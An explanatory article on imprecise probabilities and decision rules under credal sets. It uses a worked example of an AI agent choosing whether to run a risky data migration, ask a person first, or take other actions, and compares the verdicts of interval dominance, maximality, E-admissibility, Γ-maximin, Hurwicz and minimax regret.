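# How an AI agent should choose actions when its beliefs about harm are sets of probabilities

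## What does it mean to hold a set of probabilities about harm?

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that represents an agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value. Starting in the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of belief and choice on sets of distributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to establish the name. Statisticians, economists, engineers and computer scientists now use such models.

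An AI agent that can delete files or change a live system may have good reason to think an action is unlikely to do harm, but no reason to put the chance at 8% rather than 20%. The standard theory of choice requires a single probability, so an agent without one needs a further rule for deciding what to do.

### One probability gives one ranking

In expected utility theory, the standard account, each possible outcome of an action has a utility, a number for how good it is. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not. An agent that assigns rain a probability of 20% and values every dollar equally gives the bet an expected utility of 0.20 × 50 − 0.80 × 4 = 6.8. Declining is worth 0, so the agent takes the bet.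 Because each option gets a single number, the agent can always rank its options, though some may tie.

A lot depends on the 20% here, and for rain there are weather records to support it. In Elga's best-known example, a stranger on the street takes three things out of a bag. The first and third are toothpaste, one full-sized and one for travelling, and the second is a living jellyfish. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object is toothpaste? Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all look equally arbitrary, because nobody has statistics on such bags and the situation has no obvious symmetry from which to derive a probability. The natural answer is a range, say 10% to 80%.

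Thin evidence alone does not produce a range. Hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly about right. In the toothpaste case, by contrast, the evidence doesn't point to any particular probability. Elga tells the story to argue against the natural answer, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has a single sharp probability for everything. The argument relies on how an agent with a range would bet, not on the toothpaste evidence supporting a specific number.

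### Where a range comes from

The simplest reason to hold a set of probabilities is a lack of data. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. Someone who uses single probabilities will usually give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. The philosopher James Joyce objects that this conflates the balance of the evidence, which is even for both coins, with its weight, which is greater for the first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a coin known to be fair gets the single value 0.5, and the untested coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1.

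Defenders of a single distribution can reasonably reply that it does record the difference in how it responds to new data, since one more toss will barely move the estimate for the tested coin and may move the estimate for the other a good deal. But bets on the two coins still have the same expected utility today, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer a bet on the tested one. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it should have such a reason.

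A range can also come from different models that fit the same data. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on top of one frozen language model. They used different settings and different resamples of the same training data, so that the adapters represent choices the data do not settle. The range for each candidate answer runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the five adapters give it.

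Averaging the five adapters' probabilities, the usual practice, hides how much they disagree. Five adapters that each favour a different answer can have the same average as five that agree on a hedged one. The disagreement seems to track the quality of the evidence. When the researchers corrupted the context that came with multiple-choice questions, the share of questions on which the ranges singled out one answer fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. However, the width of any range built this way depends partly on how many models someone chose to train, because adding a sixth adapter can widen a range but never narrow it.

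Averaging probabilities also causes a problem when experts disagree. Suppose two reviewers check a script for two possible faults. One gives each fault a probability of 1/3, the other gives each 2/3, and both are sure that the faults are independent. Averaging their opinions gives each fault a probability of 1/2 and gives a probability of 5/18, or about 0.28, that both are present. If the faults were independent, that probability would be 0.25, so the average treats them as linked, which neither reviewer believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers to show why a set that keeps both opinions may represent a divided group better than any blend.

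Levi, Walley and Joyce hold that a single number, rather than a range, can be the wrong response to the evidence, and that even a more intelligent agent with more computing power would do no better by choosing one. Walley regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, holds that an agent can see clearly that a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

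Defenders of imprecise probabilities disagree about whether imprecision is required. Mahtani explains in the survey chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* that some only permit it. Joyce requires it in certain cases. For example, if all an agent knows is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, its beliefs must cover that whole range. If the agent also learns that the coin came from a bag in which every coin biased toward heads was matched by one equally biased toward tails, and vice versa, Joyce allows it to assign heads a probability of 0.5. So one relevant fact about where a case came from can reduce a range to a single probability.

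### A migration that may destroy records

Suppose an agent is assigned to move a company's data from one system to another. The migration may destroy records, and the agent's evidence indicates that the probability p of this is between 0.05 and 0.30.

Such a range can arise when the agent has a probability for each of two faults but doesn't know whether they tend to occur together. Suppose records are lost only if the script selects the wrong rows and the backup is unusable, and the agent gives these faults probabilities of 0.30 and 0.75. The probability of both is then at least 0.30 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.05 and at most 0.30, the smaller of the two. Multiplying them to get 0.225 would assume that the faults are independent, and the agent has no evidence for that.

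The agent's credal set is the set of probability distributions that the agent treats as compatible with its evidence. Theorists usually take the set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. Levi argues for convexity on the grounds that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them. The case of the two reviewers shows a drawback of convexity, which is that two events can be independent under both distributions but not under a weighted average of them. For the migration, the credal set contains every distribution that gives destruction a probability from 0.05 to 0.30, inclusive.

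The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Destruction has lower probability 0.05 and upper probability 0.30. Safety has lower probability 0.70 and upper probability 0.95. Each pair fixes the other, since the upper probability of harm is always 1 minus the lower probability of no harm. The two lower probabilities add up to only 0.75, and one can read the missing 0.25 as the extent to which the evidence is silent on the question. With a single distribution the missing amount is always zero. (The reading has limits. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other also produce a wide range, and there the evidence is anything but silent.)

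An action's lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected utilities across the credal set. In much of the literature, the lower expectation is called a lower prevision and interpreted as the highest price an agent would pay for an uncertain payoff.

The agent can run the migration now, run it without the usual log, run only part of it, ask a person first, or do nothing. Skipping the log lowers utility by 2 units whatever happens. A partial run gains less and puts fewer records at risk. Asking a person avoids the harm but causes a delay. Running now is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong and −40 if the migration destroys records, so if p is the probability that it destroys records, the expected utility of running now is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p.

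| Action | Utility if no harm | Utility if harm | Expected utility | Lower to upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 10 | −40 | 10 − 50p | −5 to 7.5 |
| Run without the usual log | 8 | −42 | 8 − 50p | −7 to 5.5 |
| Partial run | 4 | −16 | 4 − 20p | −2 to 3 |
| Ask a person first | 2 | 2 | 2 | exactly 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | exactly 0 |

An action's expected utility is a straight-line function of p, the probability of harm, so its lowest and highest values are at the two ends of the range. Two calculations per action are enough to find them.

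The ranking of the actions in the table depends on p. At p = 0.05, running now ranks first, with 7.5, and asking ranks fourth. At p = 0.30, asking ranks first, and running now ranks below even doing nothing. The top-ranked action changes at p = 0.16, well inside the range.

If the agent reduces the range to a single representative number, its choice of average decides whether it puts the records at risk. At the midpoint, 0.175, asking has an expected value of 2 and running now has 1.25, so asking is better. The geometric mean of the endpoints is an equally respectable average, but it is about 0.12, where running now is better, at nearly 3.9 to 2. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) makes the same point with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One bet is best if the chance is below 40%, another if it is between 40%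 and two thirds, and a third if it is higher.

Some comparisons still hold at every value of p. Running with the log beats running without it by 2, and asking beats doing nothing by 2. An agent that stored only the intervals in the last column would lose the fact that the log always helps, because −5 to 7.5 and −7 to 5.5 overlap almost entirely. Some decision rules use the whole set and others use only the endpoints, so they can disagree about the same table. Some rules only eliminate options, while others always produce a ranking.

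### What a credal set is not

A credal set differs from a single distribution with a wide spread, though the two are easy to confuse. If the agent treated p itself as uncertain and spread its belief evenly over the values from 0.05 to 0.30, it would hold a single distribution. For this choice, that is equivalent to setting p = 0.175, so the agent would again have a complete ranking with asking at the top.

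A single probability can hide differences in the evidence behind it, as an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin shows. In one tennis match, an observer knows that the players are closely matched. In another, the observer has never heard of either player. In a third, the observer knows that one player is far better, but not which. In all three matches, the observer would give the player who serves first about a 50% chance of winning.

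Levi insists that a credal set describes the agent's belief itself, not guesses about the agent's one true probability. Even when measured perfectly, the belief contains many distributions, all of them permissible for working out expected utilities, and only more evidence would narrow the set. A different agent might have a definite degree of belief that neither it nor its engineers can read off exactly, in which case better measurement would remove the range.

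The difference affects what the agent may choose, as a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. If the set lists candidates for one hidden probability, the agent can't consistently make both bets, whichever candidate is correct. On Levi's reading, the set contains permissible distributions that favour each of the four bets, so the agent may make both popular ones without contradicting itself. It remains unclear how common this pattern is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which it appeared less often than textbooks suggest.

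A set of outcomes is different from a set of probabilities. The list "records intact, records destroyed" gives the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so it stays the same whether p is 0.05 or 0.95. Conformal prediction sets are lists of this kind. A statistical method builds them from past data so that they contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. An agent that had only the list would have to include every probability distribution over those outcomes in its set. Troffaes treats this case, complete ignorance, as one extreme of the theory, and a single distribution as the other. Under complete ignorance, the lower expectation of running now drops from −5 to −40, its worst payoff.

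### What the example takes for granted

Harm in the example either happens or does not, so the range for p determines the whole credal set. With three outcomes, a range for each may not be enough to determine it. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. Those judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. A bet that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements. Under the three ranges alone it is −1/6, because the ranges omit the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw. An agent that sorted records into intact, damaged and destroyed would lose information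 in the same way if it kept only a range for each.

The utilities are exact. Someone has set the utility of losing the records at −40, and in practice that figure may be as hard to defend as any single value of p. Levi's theory also allows a set of utilities, but keeping them fixed isolates the effect of uncertainty about harm.

The range for p is also the same whichever action the agent picks, because the fault is present or absent before the agent acts. A partial run changes how much harm the fault would do, but not how likely the fault is. Troffaes calls this assumption act-state independence, and it fails when the agent's choice makes harm more or less likely.

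The definition of harm is also disputed. On the counterfactual account, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls the most widely accepted, an act harms a person who would have been better off without it. The causal accounts that *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses require the act to cause the harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still presents both kinds of account.

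## Which actions do the rules that only eliminate leave open?

An agent with a credal set can often rule out an action without being able to rank the rest. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility are rules for doing this. If the set contains a single distribution, each gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility. If it contains more than one, the rules can leave different actions open, because each uses a different test to eliminate an action. In the data migration, interval dominance leaves four of the five actions open, maximality leaves three, and E-admissibility leaves two.

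### The three tests

Write E(a, P) for the expected utility of action a under distribution P.

- Interval dominance keeps a if, for every other action b, the largest value of E(a, P) in the credal set is at least the smallest value of E(b, P).
- Maximality keeps a if, for every other action b, there is some P in the set with E(a, P) ≥ E(b, P).
- E-admissibility keeps a if there is some P in the set with E(a, P) ≥ E(b, P) for every other action b.

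The last two definitions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is some". Under maximality, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, the distribution that supports an action can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires the same distribution to support the action against every rival.

The rules are therefore nested. An E-admissible action does at least as well as every rival under a single distribution. Maximality allows a different distribution for each rival, so every E-admissible action is maximal. If a is maximal, then for each rival b there is some P under which a does at least as well as b, so a's upper expectation ≥ E(a, P) ≥ E(b, P) ≥ b's lower expectation. Every maximal action therefore survives interval dominance.

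When the agent has only two actions, each has only one rival, so maximality and E-admissibility leave the same actions open. Troffaes also points out that, under all three rules, better evidence that shrinks the credal set never leaves more actions open.

### The migration, rule by rule

For p between 0.05 and 0.30, asking a person first has the highest lower expectation, 2, so interval dominance eliminates any action whose upper expectation is below 2. The only such action is doing nothing, whose upper expectation is 0.

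Interval dominance does not eliminate the run without the usual log, which has an upper expectation of 5.5, even though the log always helps. This is because the rule compares the unlogged run at p = 0.05 with the logged run at p = 0.30, as if p could differ between the two actions. If the bottom of the range stayed at 0.05, interval dominance would eliminate the unlogged run only if the top fell below 0.09.

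Maximality takes the difference between two actions at each p before finding the worst case. It therefore drops the unlogged run, which is always 2 worse than running now, and doing nothing, which is always 2 worse than asking. It keeps the partial run, worth 4 − 20p, because neither running now nor asking is better over the whole range. Running now is better than the partial run by 6 − 30p, which is positive only below p = 0.2, and asking is better by 20p − 2, which is positive only above p = 0.1.

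But running now is better than the partial run when p is below 0.2, and asking is better than the partial run when p is above 0.1. These regions overlap and together cover the whole range, so at every p another action is better than the partial run, which is therefore not E-admissible. Even at p = 0.16, where the best action changes from running now to asking, both are worth 2 and the partial run is worth only 0.8.

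| Action | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | keeps | keeps | keeps (best up to p = 0.16) |
| Run without the usual log | keeps | drops (running now is always 2 better) | drops |
| Partial run | keeps | keeps | drops (something is better at every p) |
| Ask a person first | keeps | keeps | keeps (best from p = 0.16) |
| Do nothing | drops (0 is below 2) | drops | drops |

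Some authors, including Troffaes, first remove any action if another is at least as good in every outcome and better in at least one. This first step would remove the unlogged run before interval dominance is applied, but it doesn't fix interval dominance in general. Among Troffaes's six coin bets, one pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Neither the first step nor interval dominance removes either bet, even though the bet that pays 4 has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of heads is below 75%, which covers the whole range of 28% to 70%.

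### What a coin flip changes

Maximality also rules out the partial run if the agent can randomise. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin, runs the migration on heads and asks a person on tails. Its expected utility is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 if the fault is absent and (−40 + 2)/2 = −19 if it is present, which gives 6 − 25p overall. That exceeds the partial run's 4 − 20p by 2 − 5p, which is at least 0.5 anywhere in the range. Using a biased coin is also better than the partial run at every p in the range if the probability of heads is between about 18% and 57%.

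If the fault is present, the mixture averages −19, which is worse than the partial run's −16. Its expected value is higher only because p stays below 0.4. Troffaes gives a starker example, in which a mixture does better on average whichever way the coin lands. One of the six bets pays 2.35 on both heads and tails, and it is maximal. Suppose the agent instead takes, with probability 20%, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and otherwise a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Its average payoff is then 2.4 on either side. It is hard to see why a rule should leave the sure 2.35 open to an agent that could do this.

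No mixture can beat an E-admissible action under every P in the credal set. The action is best under some P, so any weighted average of its rivals is no better under that P. This is the core of Walley's general result that maximality and E-admissibility keep exactly the same options when the credal set is closed and the option set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

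Randomising doesn't raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach under any single distribution. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) shows that some unmixed action always reaches it. Mixtures do help identify actions that were never best. According to *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018), the mixtures that survive combine actions that tie for best under the same distribution. In the migration, those are the mixtures of running now and asking, which tie at p = 0.16.

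Whether it matters which of the two rules an agent follows depends on whether mixtures are available. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reports that Walley thought it reasonable to assume they are. Levi thinks they usually are not, and adds that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A software agent can easily draw a random number, but the people who own the records may not accept a coin flip as the reason the agent ran the migration. If they forbid choosing at random, the two rules disagree about the partial run.

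### What comparing actions in pairs can miss

Even with every mixture available, the two rules can disagree, depending on how much of its boundary the credal set contains. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues extend Walley's result to credal sets that contain none of their boundary, provided the options are mixtures of finitely many actions. They also construct a credal set that contains only part of its boundary, for which the two rules leave different actions open.

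Their example has three outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three actions. A safe action always gives a utility of 0.2. A simple bet gives a utility of 1 on the first outcome and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is p₁. A complicated bet gives utilities of −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 on the three outcomes, so its expected utility is 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂. In the credal set, p₁ is at most 1/3, and p₂ can be arbitrarily close to 2p₁ but can equal it only when p₁ is above 0.2.

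The complicated bet matches the safe action only where p₂ equals 2p₁. At all those points p₁ is above 0.2, so the simple bet is worth more than either. The complicated bet is therefore never best, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality keeps it, because no mixture of the safe action and the simple bet is better than it throughout the set. Adding the single distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes the complicated bet E-admissible, because all three actions are worth 0.2 there. Maximality keeps the same actions with or without the extra distribution, and so would any rule that relied on the same pairwise comparisons.

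This failure arises only in narrow cases, and it can't occur in the migration because the credal set there includes both endpoints. But sets with missing points have a natural interpretation. For example, someone who is sure that a coin is unfair, but knows nothing else about it, rules out only a probability of exactly one half.

Gaps in the middle of a set are more likely to matter in practice. Suppose the agent learns that one of two known tools made the backup, so p is either 0.05 or 0.30. Maximality leaves the same actions open as it would for the full range from 0.05 to 0.30, because a difference in expected utility that is positive at both values is also positive everywhere between them. E-admissibility can leave different actions open. If the partial run's utility were 2 higher in each outcome (6 and −14), it would be the best action for p between about 0.13 and 0.2, so it would be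 E-admissible for the full range but not for the two isolated values. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove more generally, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, that any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices in some decision problem, if the agent keeps exactly the options that are best under some member of the set.

### Two axioms that conflict

The disagreement over the partial run depends on which of two axioms one accepts. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) starts from an agent's choices, without assuming that the agent has probabilities. A choice function takes a finite set of actions and returns the ones the agent has not rejected. De Bock interprets a rejection as the conviction that some other available action is better, and that the agent would pay a small amount to switch to it. The agent need not know which action that is or how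 small the amount is.

This interpretation leads to a group of conditions that De Bock calls Archimedean. Adding the same payoff to every action must leave the choice unchanged. A guaranteed gain is better than nothing, and adding together or scaling up desirable gambles gives another desirable gamble. A continuity condition requires that an improvement still be an improvement when its payoff is reduced by some small enough amount. Both maximality and E-admissibility meet all of these conditions, so the conditions can't explain the difference between them.

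A further axiom, binarity, requires an action to survive exactly when it would survive a two-way choice against each of its rivals. Another, mixing, requires the agent to reject an action if it would reject that action when mixtures of its rivals were also on offer. De Bock proves that an Archimedean choice function is binary if and only if it is maximality for some set of distributions, and mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some set of distributions. A choice function that satisfies both axioms maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

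An agent with a range of probabilities therefore has to give up either binarity or mixing. Binarity requires the agent to keep the partial run as an option, because it would survive a two-way choice against any of the other four actions. Mixing requires the agent to reject it, because a coin flip between running now and asking would defeat it, and this holds even if the agent has no way to randomize.

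### Should the partial run stay open?

Levi argues that an agent should never choose an action that isn't best under any of its permissible distributions. He compares this to belief, where nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out. Someone who thinks p has one correct value, but doesn't know what it is, would also have to reject the partial run, because it isn't best at any value of p.

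Levi also objects that maximality discards information about how much is at stake. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a hypothesis, so its probability x could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can bet on the hypothesis, which pays 55 if it is true and loses 45 if it is false, or bet against it, which loses 45 if it is true and pays 55 if it is false. The agent can also decline both bets, which is worth 0. The bet on the hypothesis has a positive expected utility when x is above 0.45, and the bet against it does when x is below 0.55, so at least one bet is always better than declining. If every payoff of both bets is 10 lower, each bet wins 45 or loses 55, and declining is the best option when x is between 0.45 and 0.55.

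E-admissibility rules out declining in the original version but allows it in the less generous one. Maximality allows all three options in both versions, although choosing between the bets with a fair coin flip would guarantee an average gain of 5 in the original version and an average loss of 5 in the other.

Like Walley, Troffaes reads a lower expectation as a buying price, and derives maximality from that reading. The agent prefers a to b if it would pay something to have a instead of b, which requires a − b to have a positive lower expectation. Replacing the partial run with running now has a lower expectation of −3 (at p = 0.30), and replacing it with asking has one of −1 (at p = 0.05), so the agent wouldn't pay for either swap. If it rejects the partial run, it can't name an action that it prefers to it.

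Maximality is also more stable than E-admissibility when the list of actions changes. Jansen and colleagues call maximality a local rule, because its comparison of two actions doesn't depend on what else is available, whereas E-admissibility is global. Under E-admissibility, an agent may choose the partial run when the only alternative is running now, or when the only alternative is asking, but not when both alternatives are available. This pattern would be a mistake for an agent with a single probability. Levi accepts it, arguing that choosing an E-admissible action doesn't commit the agent to thinking it better than the others.

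Levi seems to have the stronger case when the agent can randomise, because the agent can then name something it prefers to the partial run. Without randomisation the dispute is harder to settle. The actions at issue are often hedges, which do tolerably well across the range without being best anywhere, and a cautious designer may want to keep them. The sure 2.35 in the coin example is such a hedge, and Γ-maximin, the rule that picks the action with the highest lower expectation, selects it. This matters less for the migration, because asking a person is a safer hedge than the partial run and all three rules keep it.

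Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality. They picture the credal set as a committee of experts. An action is E-admissible if at least one expert considers it the best. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert prefers it to that rival or is indifferent. The expert can be a different one for each rival, and their opinions can be far apart. The compromise limits that distance. The partial run passes only if one expert puts p at 0.2 or more and another puts it at 0.1 or less, so the rule permits it once the allowed gap is at least ten percentage points. The theory doesn't determine how large a gap to allow, so the designer has to choose it.

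### Computing the survivors

With more than two outcomes, the credal set is usually a region defined by linear constraints, such as "damage is at least as likely as destruction". Finding an action's lower expectation then means minimising a weighted sum subject to those constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The minimum always occurs at an extreme point, or corner, of the region, just as it occurs at one end of the range in the migration. Solving the linear program directly avoids listing the corners, which can be infeasible with many outcomes. Utkin and Augustin note that m outcomes can produce as many as m! corners, or over 3.6 million for ten outcomes.

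For k actions, interval dominance takes 2k − 1 linear programs, one for each action's lower expectation and one for the upper expectation of every action except the one with the highest lower expectation. Maximality takes up to k(k − 1) if the agent compares every action with every other. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) gives an algorithm that needs at most k(k − 1)/2. It picks any one distribution from the credal set and sorts the actions by expected utility under it. The top action is E-admissible and therefore maximal, and no action can dominate one ranked above it, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. Each program can also stop early, because only the sign of the answer matters. For the five migration actions, this means four to ten programs instead of up to twenty.

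Checking E-admissibility takes one program per action, although each is somewhat larger. Utkin and Augustin add a constraint for every rival, requiring the action to do at least as well, and check whether any distribution in the credal set satisfies all the constraints. For the partial run, the constraints include p ≥ 0.2 and p ≤ 0.1, so no distribution satisfies them all.

Here, checking only the corners isn't enough, even when they are known. In the coin example, the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails is best only in the middle of the range, so a program that checked only the two ends would wrongly discard it. The corner-based shortcut in a footnote of Utkin and Augustin's paper would make this mistake.

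Interval dominance is attractive mainly because it takes little computation, and it never drops an action that the other two rules would keep, so Troffaes suggested using it as a first filter. When Nakharutai and colleagues tested this on random problems with 16 to 256 actions, the filter sped up an older method that solves one large program per action. It didn't speed up their own algorithm, which was the fastest in every scenario when run without the filter. Unlike maximality and E-admissibility, interval dominance needs only an interval for each action, so it remains useful when the agent has nothing else, perhaps because another system calculated the intervals and discarded the distributions behind them.

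## What do the rules that always give a ranking choose?

The elimination rules leave at least two actions open for the migration, running it now and asking a person, and the agent can only do one of them. Other rules reach a choice by scoring every action. Below, L(a) and U(a) are the lower and upper expectations of action a, and E(a, P) is defined as before.

- Γ-maximin picks the action with the highest L(a). The Γ is a statistician's label for the set of distributions.
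- Γ-maximax picks the action with the highest U(a).
- The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, picks the action with the highest λL(a) + (1 − λ)U(a), where λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.
- The midpoint rule picks the action with the highest E(a, M), where M is the distribution at the centre of the credal set.
- Minimax regret picks the action with the lowest R(a). The regret of a under P is the expected utility of the best available action under P, minus E(a, P), and R(a) is the largest regret that any P in the set produces.

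The Hurwicz rule is Γ-maximin when λ = 1 and Γ-maximax when λ = 0. Statisticians often work with losses instead of utilities, so *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) describes the Hurwicz rule as minimising a weighted average of the upper and lower expected loss.

If the credal set is closed and convex, none of the five rules picks an action that maximality would eliminate. An action that beats another under every distribution also has the higher lower expectation, the higher upper expectation and the smaller regret. If the set is not closed, Γ-maximin can allow an action that maximality would eliminate. Schervish and colleagues give a case in which a bet's expected value is always above 0.4 but can come arbitrarily close to it, so Γ-maximin ranks the bet level with a sure 0.4.

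### Five scores for one migration

| Action | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Value at the midpoint, p = 0.175 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | −5 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 7 |
| Run without the usual log | −7 | 5.5 | −0.75 | 9 |
| Partial run | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask a person first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The agent asks under Γ-maximin and the midpoint rule, runs the migration now under Γ-maximax, and does the partial run under minimax regret. Under the Hurwicz rule, running now scores 7.5 − 12.5λ and asking scores 2, so the agent runs the migration if λ is below 0.44 and asks if λ is above it. The theory doesn't specify λ.

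The Hurwicz rule ranks these five actions as a single probability would. A higher p never raises the expected value of any of them, so every lower expectation comes from p = 0.30 and every upper expectation from p = 0.05. Weighting the two expectations is the same as setting p to 0.05 + 0.25λ, and the best action changes at λ = 0.44, which corresponds to p = 0.16. An agent that follows Γ-maximin therefore acts as if it were sure that p is 0.30.

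The resemblance ends once some action has a better outcome if harm occurs than if it doesn't. Suppose the agent can buy a data-recovery contract that brings a net loss of 1 unit if the records survive and a net gain of 9 if they don't. Its expected utility is −1 + 10p, which rises from −0.5 at p = 0.05 to 2 at p = 0.30. An agent sure that p is 0.30 would therefore prefer the contract to doing nothing. An agent using Γ-maximin values the contract at −0.5, so it prefers doing nothing. Γ-maximin uses p = 0.30 to value the migration and p = 0.05 to value the contract, although both depend on the same fault.

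Γ-maximin also ignores everything about an action except its worst case, so only the top of the range for p matters when the agent chooses between running now and asking. If the range were 0 to 0.17, the agent would still ask, because at p = 0.17 running now is worth 1.5, half a unit less than asking. To avoid that expected shortfall, it would give up as much as 8 units (at p = 0). Under minimax regret, the agent would run the migration.

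Γ-maximin can select an option that isn't best under any distribution in the credal set, such as the sure 2.35 in the coin example. If every mixture is available and the credal set is closed and convex, maximality and E-admissibility agree, so Γ-maximin selects only E-admissible options.

### Regret depends on the menu

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) credit to the statistician Leonard Savage in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. At p = 0.05, the best action is running now, worth 7.5, so asking falls short by 5.5 and the partial run by 4.5. At p = 0.30, the best action is asking, worth 2, so running now falls short by 7 and the partial run by 4. The rule therefore chooses the partial run, which never falls short by more than 4.5. Every other action falls short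 by more than that at one end of the range.

Suppose the logging service can't handle a full run, so the agent can no longer run now with the log. The best action at p = 0.05 is then the unlogged run, which is worth only 5.5 there. The largest regret from asking falls to 3.5, while the partial run still has a regret of 4 at p = 0.30. The agent therefore switches from the partial run to asking, even though it wasn't going to choose the removed action and the remaining actions haven't changed.

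Whether an action is E-admissible also depends on the menu, but removing other actions can only make it admissible, not rule it out. Under Γ-maximin, the menu doesn't affect the ranking, as Schervish and colleagues point out.

Minimax regret makes the agent's choice depend on how somebody wrote the list of actions. An agent whose software lists actions it has no permission to take would make a partial run, while the same agent with those actions removed from the list would ask. A defender of minimax regret can fairly say that regret compares an action with its alternatives and so changes when they do, but the agent's choice would still depend on how the list was written.

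If the agent can randomise, minimax regret no longer selects the partial run, because running the migration with probability 0.44 and otherwise asking has a lower largest regret, about 3.1. Applying the rules in order also avoids the partial run. Levi's own theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, applies E-admissibility first and uses other considerations, such as security, only to choose among the actions that remain. If the agent first narrowed its options to running the migration now and asking, minimax regret would then select asking.

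### Axioms for judging by the worst expectation

The case for Γ-maximin rests partly on a theorem by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who call the rule maxmin expected utility. They motivate it with a two-urn version of Ellsberg's puzzle. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People are typically indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution for urn B fits these preferences, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

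A credal set does fit. Suppose the chance of black in urn B lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. A bet on either colour then has a lower expectation of 30 from urn B and 50 from urn A. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that if the chance of one colour lies between q_min and q_max, the agent will pay up to 100·q_min for the bet on that colour and up to 100(1 − q_max) for the bet on the other.

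Gilboa and Schmeidler start from preferences between acts, which assign a lottery to each state of the world. They mix two acts state by state. A half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of what f gives there and what g gives there. Their axioms are these:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Certainty independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any h that gives the same lottery in every state.
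- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across the set. If the agent also prefers at least one act to another, there is only one such set.

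In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler first use certainty independence to derive a utility for lotteries in the ordinary way. They then assign each act the utility of the constant act that the agent likes equally well. Uncertainty aversion ensures that a mixture's value is never below the corresponding average of its parts' values. They use this to find, for each act, a distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. These distributions generate the credal set.

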